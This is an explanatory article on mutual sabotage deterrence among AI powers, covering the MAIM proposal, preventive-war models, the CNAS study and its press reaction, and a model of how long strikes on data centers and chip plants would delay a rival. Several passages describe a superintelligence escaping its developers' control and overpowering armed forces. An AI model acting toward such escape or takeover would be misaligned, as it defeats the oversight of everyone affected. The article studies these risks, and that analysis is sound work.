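# Escalation risks and off-ramps in mutual sabotage deterrence among AI powers

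## What is mutual sabotage deterrence between AI powers?

Mutual sabotage deterrence is a proposed way for rival states to stop one another from gaining a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. Each state signals to its rivals that it will disrupt any foreign AI project that threatens the balance of power, and each holds back its own most ambitious projects because it expects the same treatment. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known version of the idea, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

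The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In this debate, sabotage ranges from covert interference with a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to open cyberattacks and missile or drone attacks on a data center or its power supply.

MAIM began as a response to a proposal that the United States race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Washington set up a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Hendrycks rejected such a program in a podcast interview, saying that the United States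 could no longer count on a large lead over China and could not build in secret (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, he said, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons and AI research. A state that had it alone might gain a strategic monopoly, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might, for example, make the oceans transparent enough to find missile submarines, locate mobile launchers on land, or design a missile defense that works. Any of these would weaken a rival's ability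 to respond to a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize any one weapon less than how quickly such a state could invent and field the next one.

That is the danger if the state keeps control of its system. It might also lose control, which would put every country at risk, including its own allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes this as a dilemma in which a successful project leads to one of these two outcomes and rivals suffer in both. Rivals are therefore hard to reassure, because the state would have to convince them both that its safety engineering can keep superintelligence under control and that it will use superintelligence peacefully.

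AI that helps people make biological weapons mainly strengthens terrorists and weak states, so Hendrycks expects the great powers to cooperate to limit its spread rather than sabotage each other over it.

An intelligence recursion could turn a modest lead into a monopoly. In a recursion, AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous research; AI that merely helps human researchers does not count. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed. The whole argument depends on the premise that a recursion could create such a decisive lead, which is contested. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with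 no single moment at which one country could take over. If he is right, rivals never face a last chance to strike, so they are under much less pressure to do so.

The next step in the argument is that rivals can disrupt such a project. Training a frontier model spreads one computation over many thousands of advanced chips that must keep exchanging results, which favors packing them into a limited number of very large sites with a great deal of electric power. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these sites hold hardware worth billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They add that security at most AI labs is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that projects are easy to see and disrupt as long as frontier training needs so many chips,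 but they warn that this could change. But Mazarr describes hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, more than either could hit without nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will disrupt a project that looks like a bid for dominance, because they fear the outcome and have the opportunity to prevent it. Other governments will foresee this and have little reason to fund a project they expect to lose. Hendrycks imagines competition moving into robotics, chip-making and drones. Superintelligence could still be developed eventually, since rivals might tolerate a project that shared its benefits or ran under joint control.

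### Who the AI powers are

In late 2026 the United States and China lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues give much weight to the fact that both have nuclear weapons. The gap between the two countries in AI is probably a matter of months, according to an estimate that Hendrycks and Khoja take from two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. The AI contest could also worsen the older dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status Beijing contests.

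Russia is the awkward case because it has a nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which MAIM's proponents present their argument to TIME's readers, names Vladimir Putin as a leader who has little chance of getting the technology first but might still threaten sabotage as the United States came close. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a state in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. "Mutual" describes such a state poorly, because it has no frontier project of its own to lose and the prospect of sabotage in return does little to restrain it.

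### Punishment, denial and the difference from MAD

Deterrence means making an action less attractive so that another party decides against it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the action will fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment persuades the other side that the action will leave it worse off even if it succeeds, as when states threaten sanctions in response to an invasion.

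Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the purest form of deterrence by punishment. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains it with the United States and China. If either launched a nuclear attack, the other would very likely still be able to retaliate with devastating effect, so neither attacks. MAD therefore depends on each country being able to launch a second strike with forces that survive the first.

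A short calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the point exactly. Suppose a state weighs a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D the damage the state suffers if the enemy does reply, and I the fixed cost of the attempt. The expected gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I, so the strike breaks even only when

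V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With illustrative values of 100 for D and 1 for I, the prize must be worth 102 if the strike has an even chance of working, and 10,000 if it has one chance in a hundred. A secure arsenal pushes π toward zero, so the required prize grows without limit and each side can safely wait.

In the same paper's model of an AI race, waiting is dangerous for the state in second place. If the leader builds AGI and controls it, the leader dominates the second state, which cannot strike back. If the leader loses control, both states are ruined. The model assumes that coming first means total domination, which Mazarr doubts, but it shows why someone who accepts that assumption would want to act early.

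Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before it delivers, so the threat is mainly one of denial. Mazarr objects that this inverts MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say that critics make too much of the comparison with MAD. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also point out that MAIM does not require identifying the saboteur, because a government can fear losing its project without knowing who would wreck it.

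Deterrence theorists often consider denial steadier than punishment and less likely to escalate, provided the threat is credible. But MAIM includes a proposed series of increasingly hostile acts, and the most severe extend beyond AI projects to other assets and to general hostilities. At that point, as MIRI observes, the threat has become one of punishment. The less a state can achieve through sabotage alone, the more it has to rely on these most severe acts.

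Writers on MAIM sometimes call the attacks "preventive" and sometimes "preemptive". Strictly, a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. Most attacks under MAIM would be preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and any weapons would come after that. The attacker would therefore be acting on a forecast of a rival's power, without visible signs of an imminent strike.

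### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a descriptive claim and a normative claim that are easy to confuse. It argues that incentives already push states toward this standoff, whether or not anyone endorses it, and that states should accept the standoff, keep it working and make it less dangerous.

The strength of the descriptive claim varies. The paper describes the world as "already approaching" such a dynamic, while the TIME version says "we may soon enter" one. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not saying that China was then discussing anything of the kind.

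Little has happened since then to support the stronger wording. In 2026, Mazarr found that neither government was thinking in these terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The United States also appears to have no declared posture, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies the lack of a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap. The paper suggests responses that include sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

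Some evidence points the other way. In September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, as Gunitsky reports in *We're all going to die?* (2026), but this was far from a threat to disable anything. Covert sabotage might also leave no public trace, so its apparent absence is weak evidence that none has occurred. On balance, the descriptive claim is most defensible as a forecast that leaders will have strong reasons to consider sabotage if they come to believe a rival is close to a monopoly. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that they believe this.

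The normative claim needs separate support. Its proponents want governments to agree on graduated responses, site data centers away from cities, avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggest a planned breakout, and open those projects to some inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for the dangers of any race for superintelligence, and they present their proposals as a way to impose rules on preemption that would happen anyway. This is a good reply if the forecast of preemption is right. Otherwise, a public doctrine of sabotage might create the expectations it was meant to manage, and Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

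Some analysts also take the danger seriously but reject mutual sabotage deterrence as the remedy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that each make its AI industry hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose relying on resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover.

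### From sabotage to war, and back

Both camps worry about escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and nobody puts cooperative measures in place, "escalation is unavoidable". Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage threats with one like today's, in which governments regulate AI companies lightly. They judge that the threats would slow AI development and so lower the risk of losing control of AI from high to medium, but would raise the risk of war from medium to high. These ratings are the opinions of researchers who favor an internationally agreed halt.

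Sabotage could escalate into a conventional or even a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side. There are many smaller steps between a covert cyberattack and that extreme, and at each one a government could misread its rival's purpose.

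The other question is what could prevent the process or stop it once it starts. Candidates include an agreed order of responses, remote siting, spare capacity, inspections, advance notice of large training runs, hotlines and promises of restraint. An off-ramp has to let a government step back without accepting defeat, even while it still suspects that its rival is about to win.

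## Why is a state most exposed to attack just before it takes the lead?

A government that attacks a rival's AI project under MAIM does so because it expects to become much weaker than its rival and fears what the rival will do then. Political scientists studied this situation long before AI. A leading explanation for preventive war is that a state growing stronger cannot make promises about its future conduct that a weakening rival can trust.

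Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that roughly agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. First, each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. Second, no higher authority enforces agreements between states, so the stronger side may later break a deal that suits both sides today.

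The second reason is the commitment problem. Fearon attributes preventive war to this problem rather than to growth in power itself. A declining state has little reason to fight a rising neighbor if the neighbor can commit to continuing to treat it well. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies preemptive attacks.

### A worked example

A small model shows when the problem leads to an attack. Two states share a stake worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. Both value the next period at d times the present one, with d slightly below 1, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1−d). Each side loses c by fighting, and the winner gets the whole stake permanently. The declining state would win with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it waited one period.

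Fighting now is worth p1/(1−d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over in this period is the entire stake, worth 1. After that, the declining state can count only on what it could win by fighting later, which is p2/(1−d) − c, or on nothing if that figure is negative. So it attacks if

p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d·max(0, p2/(1−d) − c).

If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 1, the whole stake is worth 10, and fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. If waiting lowers its chance of winning only to p2 = 0.45, a later war is worth 3.5 and peace now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than attacking. If waiting lowers its chance to 0.1, a later war is worth nothing and peace now is worth only 1, so attacking is better. Attacking becomes the better choice when p2 drops below about 0.43.

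Both states would be better off with a deal than a war. If fighting destroys as much value for the rising state as for the declining one, a war leaves each with an expected 4 and wastes the other 2. If the rising state instead gave up 45% of the stake in every period, the declining state would get 4.5 and the rising state would keep 5.5. But after one period the rising state would have no reason to keep giving up that share, and the declining state can foresee this.

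The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 10% over eight periods, by five percentage points each time. The declining state never gains by attacking, because at every step the rising state can offer enough to make up for the small coming loss. If the same fall happens in a single step, it leads to war.

The risk of nuclear escalation makes attacking less attractive. Suppose the attack has a chance q of escalating to a nuclear exchange in which the attacker loses 40, four times everything at stake. When p2 is 0.1, attacking is then worth 4 − 40q and peace is worth 1, so attacking is better only if q is below 7.5%. If the attacker would lose 400, the limit would be 0.75%. Nobody knows what q would be for a strike on a data center, and two governments could estimate it very differently.

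All of these numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that war settles the dispute forever, whereas attacking an AI project might delay it by only a few months. It also assumes that each government knows exactly how the odds will move. It leaves out third countries, the possibility that the leader loses control of its system and ruins both states, and milder options such as covert sabotage, which a government would probably try first. The model can identify when an attack becomes tempting, but it cannot predict whether one will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* cautions more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

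### The window of exposure

If superintelligence would be as powerful as MAIM's proponents expect, a project to build it is an unusually severe case of the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains that a country that breaks a treaty today loses trade and military cooperation, which makes its promises somewhat credible. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so nothing would hold it to its earlier agreements. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would then gain such an advantage. It adds that rivals would have no reason to fight over superintelligence if the leader could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, because accepting this would be far better for them than risking a nuclear war.

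A state is most exposed to attack shortly before its lead becomes usable. A project may alarm rivals as soon as they learn that AI systems are designing their own successors, but it protects its owner only once the owner has turned the new capability into weapons, cyber defenses or industrial output that its armed forces can use. In between, a rival still has a good chance of winning but expects that chance to fall sharply. In the worked example, the rival has reason to attack once it expects its later chance of winning to fall below 0.43. If it expects that chance to fall as low as 0.1, it has reason to attack until its present chance drops to 0.2, when fighting is no longer worthwhile and it gives in. On Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable for a recursion, the interval between alarm and protection could last months or years.

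The United States and China already have nuclear weapons and large conventional forces, so the leader has some protection in the meantime. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that these forces do much to discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry. However, a limited or ambiguous attack carries little risk of a nuclear reply if it stays below some threshold, and neither side knows in advance where that threshold lies. An attack during this window is therefore most likely to take the form of sabotage.

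Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter a trailing state, which has less to lose from a general setback to AI and may even welcome one. Mueller compares this to a chess exchange in which a losing player gladly gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter the trailing state, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and such a threat is harder to believe when the original attack was small.

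Mueller adds that a state might attack its rivals just after developing AGI, to keep them from catching up. The trailing state could then be exposed to attack as soon as the leader's advantage became usable, and if it foresaw this, it would have another reason to act early.

Writers disagree about whether it would help to pass through the window quickly. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, since competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless. The worked example gives Brundage some support, because a faster race shortens the window but also makes the rival's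 prospects fall more steeply, which is what makes an attack worthwhile. Transparency can correct only mistaken fears, so it does not help when a rival correctly sees that it is about to lose.

### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that the main assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want their country to race assume that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, they have strong grounds to attack before the race ends. And if the racing state loses control of its system, then by the same assumption that system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, including the state's own.

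Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might race safely, without provoking war, if its rivals did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. They consider secrecy probably impossible at the scale required. Relying on rivals' ignorance is a poor strategy once governments discuss superintelligence openly. The remaining exception applies only while the race is close. In a close race, no state can be confident of gaining the lead that was supposed to justify racing, and once a state pulls clearly ahead, the exception no longer protects it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes a similar case to American readers, citing chip export controls and a presidential order to speed up the building of AI infrastructure as signs that Washington was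 moving toward a race.

This argument assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive. If it wouldn't be, states lose their main reason both to race and to attack a rival that is ahead.

A mathematical model of the race from RAND helps explain why states might accelerate despite their exposure to attack. In the model, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks, which include an uncontrolled AI, misuse by non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict. The model suggests that incentives will favor acceleration until states have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge requires each government to understand the danger, know that the other understands it, know that the other knows this, and so on. Without that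 assurance, a worried government may speed up because it cannot tell whether its rival is worried enough to slow down, even if it is fully aware of its own exposure to attack. RAND presents the model as a simplification, and because it uses perceived benefits and risks, it cannot show whether those perceptions are correct.

Some leading AI companies want a larger gap between the United States and China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do this, they would have to stop China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic expects such a lead to strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. That may be right if Beijing thinks the lead is tolerable and temporary. But if Beijing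 believes that a year's lead is enough to decide everything, the commitment problem would lead it to fear an effort to lock one in more than anything else.

### The CNAS study and the talk of strikes

Most of this literature imagines the United States in front. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, also considered the reverse. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, makes no prediction about whether or when AGI will arrive. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices that Washington and Beijing would face in four phases:

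- both states are pursuing AGI;
- one state is on the cusp of it;
- one state has it and the other does not;
- both states have it.

The second phase corresponds to the window of exposure, when the state about to take the lead has to decide whether to press on and its rival has to decide whether to intervene while it still can. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually or its emergence is hard to observe. A government could then miss the window, or act because it wrongly believed the window had opened.

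*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the study on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Conventional bombs could also destroy data centers, but Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps* on the French site Developpez.com.

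One of CNAS's nine recommendations is that Washington run a scenario exercise to explore when and how it might step in to prevent China from building AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar exercises that RAND already runs, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AGI crisis. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and that it open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

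In early September 2026, Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were warranted. The press coverage that followed was much blunter. The headline of a German report, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), calls the idea that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers a crazy proposal. A Chinese report, 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), says the think tank proposed attacking Chinese data centers and relays the charge that the idea is extremely reckless. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, is similarly blunt.

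These headlines go further than the study. None of the nine recommendations in its executive summary is to strike anything, and the one about intervention is to hold an exercise. Stokes did discuss strikes on data centers as an option that the government should examine in advance, but he did not advise carrying them out, and he acknowledged that they could start a general war.

Chinese commentators still took the discussion as a threat. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report. He proposed retaliating against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said his purpose was to deter an attack. A Shanghai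 AI researcher also condemned the proposal, in 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the talk of attack to American anxiety. In Washington, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit, also criticized the idea, saying that attacking data centers because they might one day run AGI would recklessly risk war between two nuclear powers.

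Hu was trying to raise Americans' estimate of q, the chance of nuclear escalation in the worked example. He holds no office that would let him commit China to anything, so his article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. But the episode illustrates a problem with planning in public. When a proposal to study intervention is published, Beijing learns something about the risk it would run as it neared AGI, which gives it a reason to hide its progress or protect its data centers sooner.

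### Doubts that a lead would be decisive

Fearon does not think AGI would shift power as drastically as the case for preventive attack requires, although that case rests on his account of the commitment problem. In his 2025 essay, he argues that AGI could undo the nuclear standoff only by enabling a first strike that disarms the enemy or by providing a nearly perfect defense, and he considers both unlikely.

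A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success, and the target could make this harder by using decoys or moving its missile submarines to inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, including underwater drones and smuggling. A state without AGI could use most of these countermeasures. Russia's work on a nuclear-powered torpedo, which appears to be partly motivated by worry about American missile defenses, suggests that threatened states do look for them.

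Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Similarly, if China or the United States fell behind in AI, it could still resist on matters vital to it. In the worked example, p2 would therefore stay fairly close to p1 where survival is at stake, so peace would remain the better choice.

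He also objects to the habit of assuming that AGI could do anything physics permits. If the imagined threat had no limit, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere at once, and a government could not safely trust even its own leaders with AGI. Discussing policy therefore requires some judgment about what AGI could not do.

Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion and conquest. He concedes that AGI could help its first user seize less vital territory, and gives the example of China trying to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that modest gains in the ability to find nuclear weapons could set off a dangerous arms race, and that fear of a first strike could make an existing crisis worse. His countermeasures take time to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state with superintelligence would invent new weapons faster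 than its rivals could respond. A long list of possible defenses only partly addresses that concern.

A lead could also be too short to use, or take too long to turn into power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another essay in the collection, expect the major powers to reach the important milestones at nearly the same time. They add that uncertainty about how large a temporary lead was and how long it would last would discourage dramatic moves to exploit it. CNAS identifies five ways AGI could alter the balance of power, from economic growth to new military capabilities, but doubts that any would happen automatically. A state would have to find uses for AGI that are valuable and cheaper than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, supply chains and trained soldiers.

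If a state turns its AI lead into power slowly, a preventive attack is less tempting to rivals who see power shifting a little at a time, because they can bargain at each step. But slowness also lengthens the period in which the leader's technology alarms rivals and does not yet protect the leader. This second effect would outweigh the first if rivals believed that the benefits would eventually come all at once.

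### What leaders would have to believe

A government will attack in the window only if it notices the shift, expects it to be decisive and thinks force would stop it. Outsiders will find progress toward AGI hard to measure precisely, and Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual rate. Even if a disarming first strike were technically impossible, a rival's leaders could launch a preventive attack if they were convinced that such a strike was about to become possible.

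Leaders may also not believe that a real shift is coming, or may see it and not mind much. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal what it needs and put the technology to better use. Sabotage would undermine that strategy by damaging the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private company. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A government that does not expect AGI to decide the contest has little reason to risk a war over it.

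Mueller thinks more broadly that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because their costs are obvious and most leaders avoid knowingly taking large risks. Desperation can override this caution, as it did in Japan in 1941, and he can imagine Chinese leaders becoming similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring. The US government would find this advice difficult to carry out, because AI companies have more influence than it does over beliefs about AGI, and they attract investment by promising that AGI will transform everything.

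## How much delay would sabotage buy?

Before attacking a rival's AI project, a government would want to know how long the project would take to recover. If work could restart within months, the attacker would soon face the same danger from a more hostile rival. Wildeford doubts that sabotage would reliably stop a project, because a country can rebuild its data centers or move training to other sites.

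In a 2026 model of physical strikes on AI chips and chip factories, strikes delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years if the attacked country keeps racing. An attack in the last year before superintelligence gains no more than three years in any of the model's scenarios. Even extensive strikes would therefore only postpone a determined rival's project.

### How the strike model works

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, each chip does the work of two. The model sets effective compute targets for two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

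The model then estimates how much hardware each country will have. It takes overall growth from Romeo Dean's forecast of global AI compute, and the division of compute among countries and sites from data by the research group Epoch AI. The data on China are sparse, so its share comes from a separate estimate of about 14% of the world total. The model lowers this to 9% by the date of the strikes, assuming that China will by then have lost some of its access to American chips, whether imported, smuggled or used remotely.

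Hardware also drives software progress in the model. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and they increasingly use AI systems to design and run the tests. Algorithms therefore improve more slowly when chips are destroyed, but sabotage cannot undo improvements a country has already made.

Each simulation removes some hardware and measures how much later the country reaches its target. The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defending government hands the surviving chips to its leading AI company.

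### What each kind of strike achieves

Attacking only the largest data centers achieves little. In the model, destroying anywhere from 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute has only a small effect on the timeline, because the country adds more computing power each year than it did the year before, and the new hardware soon outweighs the losses.

Attacking the supply chain alone can cause nearly ten times as much delay. Only about ten plants make or package the most advanced AI chips, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years. But such an attack works only if it happens early, because by the time AI systems are visibly powerful, the defender will have installed most of the chips it needs.

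Hitting data centers and the supply chain together keeps the attack effective until later in the race but adds little to the maximum delay. The longest delays come from sustained destruction, in which the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of the compute the defender adds each month.

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year. An attack on its data centers destroys 90% of the stock, and an attack on the supply chain permanently cuts new deliveries by 90%. The delay then depends on how much compute the project still needs:

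| Attack | Project needs 8 times today's compute | Project needs twice today's compute | Project needs only today's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers alone | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Supply chain alone | 3.1 years | 2.5 years | None |
| Both | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

A project that needs eight times today's compute would get most of its chips from future deliveries, so destroying today's chips delays it little. A project that already has enough chips is unaffected by a cut in deliveries. An attack that destroys 90% of existing chips and also cuts deliveries by 90% leaves the country with a tenth of its planned compute at every date. If that compute was planned to double every year, the attack sets the country back about 3.3 years.

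These figures count only chips. If software efficiency also doubled every year regardless of the attack, effective compute would quadruple annually, and the combined attack would cause a delay of only about 1.7 years. The delay would be longer if losing chips also slowed software research, as the strike model assumes. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar figure by a different method, estimating that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of about one to two years.

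### Seizing the surviving chips

A government under attack could also take chips from other users and give them to its leading AI company. In the model, this company is assumed to receive 90% of the country's surviving compute and of any compute added later, and to use all of it for research. Under these assumptions, the reallocation nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and the supply chain.

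Suppose the leading company had 20% of the country's compute before the attack and used 37% of that to serve customers, as the model assumes. That would have left 12.6% of national compute for its research. If strikes destroyed 90% of the country's chips and the company received nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 9% of the original total for research. The project that worried the attacker would have lost less than 30% of its compute, despite the 90% national loss.

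With these numbers, any strike that destroyed less than 86% of national compute would leave the company with more research capacity than before. A weak attack on the supply chain can have the same effect. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten the US government into concentrating chips that many companies had been sharing.

A government could seize commercial AI chips without being attacked first, but doing so in peacetime would shut down much of the commercial AI industry and face opposition from the companies and customers who depend on it. An attack would make seizure politically much easier.

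### How far to trust the estimates

The model assumes that the defender will stay in the race and spend whatever it takes to keep its construction plans on schedule. But investors and insurers might abandon data centers that had become military targets. The government could replace their money, or it might decide that the race was no longer worth the cost. Strikes could therefore delay a less committed defender for longer than estimated.

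The results also depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. If software improves more slowly than in the model, replacing chips becomes more important and strikes cause a longer delay. The target count assumes that companies continue to put most of their chips in very large sites. Smaller, scattered sites would be harder to destroy.

The model's figures are rough because they combine uncertain forecasts of hardware, software and the compute that superintelligence requires. The ranking of the strategies is more reliable, because most of it follows from fast growth in the number of chips. The model covers only attacks on compute, so it does not estimate the effect of a campaign against other parts of an AI program.

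### What a short delay means for escalation

A delay of a year or two could still matter a lot. The United States and China are so close in AI that a successful one-sided attack could change who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will prevent a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement, but they do not expect it to hold forever. For this to work, the delay from sabotage has to be long enough for governments to negotiate, and they have to use it to do so.

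Attacks are most effective early, when the case for them is weakest. Years before superintelligence, an attacker could do lasting damage by hitting a few chip plants, but it would have little evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous. Once that evidence appeared, the chips would already be in place, and the attacker would have to hit data centers inside the rival's territory. A cautious government that waited for proof would therefore face a larger and more dangerous operation that would delay the rival less.

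The model suggests that a delay of several years would require hitting several dozen targets, some of them more than once because they contain several buildings. Iran's targeting of a data center in Bahrain, reported by the newsletter Memorandum, was much smaller. An operation against dozens of targets is hard to keep limited. If destroying a handful of data centers were enough, the attacker could present the strike as a single restricted act and offer talks immediately afterwards.

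China would find such an attack especially difficult. It would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home. China also relies on American-designed chips, so an attack on the plants that make them would slow its own AI program. The United States would have fewer targets, but it would still be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

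A lasting halt would require the attacker to keep finding and destroying new data centers after the first strike, or to also attack targets other than compute. Either course would look increasingly like an ordinary war, and the attacker could not easily offer peace while still bombing new construction.

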